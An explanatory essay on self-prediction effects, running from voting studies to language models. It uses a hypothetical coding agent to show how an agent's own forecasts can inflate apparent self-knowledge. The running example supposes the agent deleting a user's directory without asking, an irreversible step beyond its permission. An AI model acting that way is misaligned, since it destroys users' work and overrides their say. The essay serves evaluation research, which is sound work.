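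Greenwald and colleagues tested the effect on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they phoned 60 registered students and asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. Voting records showed that 81% of them voted, compared with 57% of the other 28. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and missed it under a stricter version of the test. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, the difference was about ten points and could easily have been due to chance.

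The callers also asked students who said they would vote to give their most important reason, so giving a reason may have mattered more than making a forecast. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* describes a replication that separated the two. Before a primary election in 2000, researchers asked some voters for a prediction, some for a reason, some for both and some for neither. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups.

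Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, ran a much larger experiment with 287,228 registered Democrats before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary. Among the people their callers reached, asking whether they intended to vote raised turnout by an estimated 2.0 percentage points (standard error 1.5), so the true effect could be zero. Other callers also asked what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. These calls raised turnout by 4.1 points, but the experiment was not precise enough to show how much came from the prediction and how much from the plan.

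Reviews that pool many kinds of behaviour find a small effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Another review, which covered questions of any sort, found an effect of 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), a press release about a review of 104 studies, is more favourable and describes the changes in behaviour as consistent. Predicting an action probably makes people somewhat more likely to take it, but the 24-point effect in the first voting experiment now looks like an overestimate.

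Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) suggest that people later recall their prediction and use it to guide their actions. This resembles the context route, in which a language model continues a text that contains its own forecast. The UC Irvine release instead attributes the effect to the discomfort people feel if they don't act as they said they would.

People often fail to do what they have said they will do. According to an article in The Psychologist, 83% of students forecast that they would buy a daffodil for charity, but only 43% did. They forecast that 56% of other students would buy one, which was much closer. These figures don't show whether making a forecast increased the number of buyers.

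The voting experiments also can't separate the effect of being asked for a prediction from the effect of the prediction itself, because every student whom Greenwald and colleagues asked predicted that they would vote. The researchers couldn't make half of them predict that they would stay at home. With a language model, a researcher can write either prediction into the context.

### How one answer changes the next

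In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as the answer to the first question, then measured the model's answer to the second. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. The study tested answers to ordinary questions rather than forecasts of the model's own actions.

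The measure of the effect is

κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second answer | first answer "No")

where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of answering "Yes". A positive κ means that the second answer moves in the same direction as the first. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, changing the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

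In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, saying "Yes" once made the model more likely to say it again (a positive κ) in fewer than half of the pairs of questions. Some negative values make sense, because someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't be the whole explanation, since all the models answered the same questions and the share of pairs with a positive κ ranged from 12% to 100%. In one Qwen model, the share rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong changed the opening instructions so that the model answered as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

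Armstrong also found a shared direction in each model's activations by subtracting the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" and averaging over many questions. Removing the variation along this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-trained models. The first answer therefore affects the second largely through this direction. In two small Qwen3 models, however, removing it also reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction seems to represent part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as any commitment to the earlier answer.

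If self-forecasts work in a similar way, answering "No, I would ask first" could make the coding agent less likely to ask under some instructions. Armstrong's experiment didn't test this, because the inserted text was a one-word opinion that the model never had to act on.

### A plan that the agent must follow

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied how committing to a stated plan affects an agent. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions by searching for documents, with ten runs for each question. At the third step, they told the agent in one set of runs to state a strategy and follow it without changing it. In another set, they added neutral text of the same length, which told the agent to carry on as normal. They added no text to a third set.

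They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs on the same question, by dividing the standard deviation by the mean:

| Text added at the third step | Variation in the number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit to a strategy | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text, and this result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15%, which was significant before the correction (p = 0.044) but not after it (p = 0.088). More than half of the 28% reduction arose because the agent varied more with the neutral text than with no added text. It is therefore unclear whether commitment makes an ordinary agent steadier.

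Commitment did not make the agent more accurate. On each of four questions, the ordinary agent consistently gave the same wrong answer, and the committed agent was also consistently wrong. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt as a general remedy because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the plan because the prompt also told the agent not to change strategies. Any added steadiness could have come from that instruction. Two runs with the same number of steps may also follow different plans. To test whether the stated plan matters, researchers could remove the instruction, replace the agent's plan with one from another run and check which plan the agent follows.

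### Forecasts in a trust game

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models, two from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, to forecast their own moves in a trust game. Each model played a character. In each of six rounds, it received $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player returned some of it according to a fixed rule, such as never returning more than $1.

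The model forecast how much it would send in each round, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the amounts it actually sent. In most cases, the error grew from the first round to the sixth. The exceptions were the smaller Llama model's games against players who returned up to $3 or $5, where the error stayed flat or fell slightly.

These errors don't measure how a forecast affects what the model does next, because the model seems to have played without seeing its forecast. The playing prompt contained the character, the rules and the results of earlier rounds, but it had no place for the forecast. It also apparently left out the other player's rule, which the forecasting prompt described, and this difference may account for some of the error. If the forecast had stayed in the context, the model could have followed it, and later rounds might have matched it much better.

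In another part of the study, Mannekote and colleagues did put earlier statements into the playing prompt. These were beliefs about which kinds of people are more trusting, such as that more open people trust others more. They then measured how well the order implied by these beliefs matched the amounts different characters sent, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding a model's own beliefs raised the match from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about 0 in Gemma.

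When the researchers slightly altered the beliefs before adding them, the match with the altered order was only 0.30 in the larger Llama model and −0.14 in the smaller one. If the Llama models had simply followed whatever beliefs the prompt contained, they should have followed the altered ones about as well as their own. Their own beliefs may have fitted behaviour they already tended towards. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 characters and short rankings.

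### Separating self-knowledge from self-fulfilment

Researchers can separate a model's self-knowledge from the effect of its forecast by running the same tasks under four conditions:

1. **No forecast.** The agent acts without anyone asking what it will do. This gives its ordinary behaviour.
2. **Separate forecast.** The agent makes a forecast in one session, and the researchers compare it with what the agent does in the sessions without a forecast. The forecast can't influence those acts, so this tests self-knowledge.
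3. **Own forecast, then act.** The agent makes a forecast and acts with the forecast in its context. This gives the agreement that a user would see.
4. **Assigned forecast, then act.** The researchers choose a forecast at random, write it into the agent's turn and let the agent act. This measures how much the forecast changes the act.

Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment resembles the third condition. The questionnaire experiments described earlier compared the second and third conditions. Adding the fourth would have shown how much of the agreement came from the statement itself.

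Suppose the developer gives the coding agent many directories, and each time the agent either asks first or deletes without asking. The developer assigns one of two forecasts to each session at random. The agent asks in 85% of sessions with the forecast "I would ask first" and in 20% of sessions with "I would delete it". Random assignment makes the directories in the two groups alike on average, so the difference of 65 percentage points is the effect of the forecast. With 400 sessions in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points.

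If a share p of all sessions contains the forecast "I would ask first", assigned without regard to the directory, the overall rate of asking is

0.85p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.65p

This is a response function with a fixed point where p = 0.20 + 0.65p, so p = 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. An agent that forecast asking in 57% of sessions, regardless of the directory, would also ask in 57% of them. If the agent instead states a probability, the developer has to assign several values, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, to check whether the response is linear between 0% and 100%.

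The assigned forecasts should be sentences the agent wrote in other sessions, so that unusual wording doesn't affect the result. They should appear in the agent's own turn, because the agent might treat a forecast in the developer's message as an instruction. Another group of sessions could contain the developer's question followed by a neutral reply, because the sessions without a forecast don't include the question, and being asked "Will you run that command without checking with me?" may itself make the agent more careful.

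### Why forecasts and acts can agree without self-knowledge

If a developer chose the agent's forecast by tossing a coin, these numbers mean the agent would ask in 85% of the sessions where the forecast was "ask" and delete in 80% of those where it was "delete". The forecast would therefore match the act 82.5% of the time on average. A coin toss contains no information about the agent, so all the agreement above 50% would come from the forecast's effect.

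The developer has to compare different situations to find out whether the agent's own forecasts contain self-knowledge. If two sessions contain the same request and the same forecast, word for word, the agent is equally likely to ask in both, whether it wrote the forecast or the developer inserted it. This may not hold if the agent did hidden reasoning before its own forecast and that reasoning stayed in the context. Self-knowledge can improve the match between forecast and action only if the agent more often forecasts that it will ask in directories where it is more inclined to ask.

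Suppose half of the directories look risky and half look harmless, and the agent asks at these rates:

| Directory | No forecast | Assigned "I would ask first" | Assigned "I would delete it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks risky | 60% | 95% | 30% |
| Looks harmless | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 85% | 20% |

The next table shows how often forecasts made in four different ways would be right. The middle column shows how often they match what the agent does in sessions where nobody asked for a forecast, and the last column shows how often they match when the forecast is in the agent's context.

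| How the agent forecasts | Right about sessions without a forecast | Matches the act in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask" for risky directories, "delete" for harmless ones | 70% | 92.5% |
| Always "ask" | 40% | 85% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 82.5% |
| "Delete" for risky directories, "ask" for harmless ones | 30% | 72.5% |

An agent whose forecasts are the exact opposite of its own tendencies still acts as it forecast almost three quarters of the time. An agent that always forecasts that it would ask predicts its actions better than a coin flip when it acts with the forecast in its context, but worse when the forecast can't affect the action. Comparing two agents by how often their forecasts match their actions within one session can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

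山口 (Yamaguchi), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, describes the same problem in surveys. If stating an intention makes people act on it, the survey question appears to predict behaviour well because it helped produce that behaviour. Yamaguchi calls this the self-generation of predictive validity and argues that Sherman's results are indirect evidence for it.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied a predictor that forecast other people's actions, not its own. They had 201 people play five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's problem and told them that an AI system was predicting their choices. In fact, the system had no information and made the same prediction every time, "one box" for some players and "both boxes" for the rest. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last because the players changed their behaviour.

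The increase came mainly from players for whom the system always predicted both boxes. Their closed box was always empty, so they may simply have learned that taking it alone paid nothing. Whatever their reason, someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the system was learning to predict the players better.

### Asking a model in advance

Suppose the coding agent answers "I would ask first" in 90% of sessions, whatever the directory. If the developer poses the question at the start of each working session, the agent asks before deleting in 78.5% of them (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20%), and its forecast matches its action in 84.5%. The agent will ask in only 40% of sessions when other users run it without that question, but the developer might conclude from these results that it predicts its own behavior well and asks before deleting nearly four times out of five.

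The first two conditions show how the agent behaves when nobody asks for a forecast, and how well it can predict this behavior. If the agent will always be asked for a forecast in use, the developer should include that question in the test. The test should also use the same system instructions as in use, since Armstrong found that changing the instructions could reverse the effect of an earlier answer. For example, suppose the agent asked first 40% of the time after an assigned "I would ask first" and 70% of the time after an assigned "I would delete it". Forecasts assigned by coin toss would then match its actions only 35% of the time, and an agent with some self-knowledge could look as though it had none.

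A developer might also ask for a forecast to make the agent more careful. With these numbers, doing so nearly doubles how often the agent asks before deleting, from 40% to 78.5%. But in the 10% of sessions where the agent answers "I would delete it", it asks only 20% of the time, half as often as it would have without the forecast question. The developer could stop those sessions before the agent starts work. Alternatively, the developer could remove the agent's permission to delete files, which would protect the directory whatever the agent forecasts.
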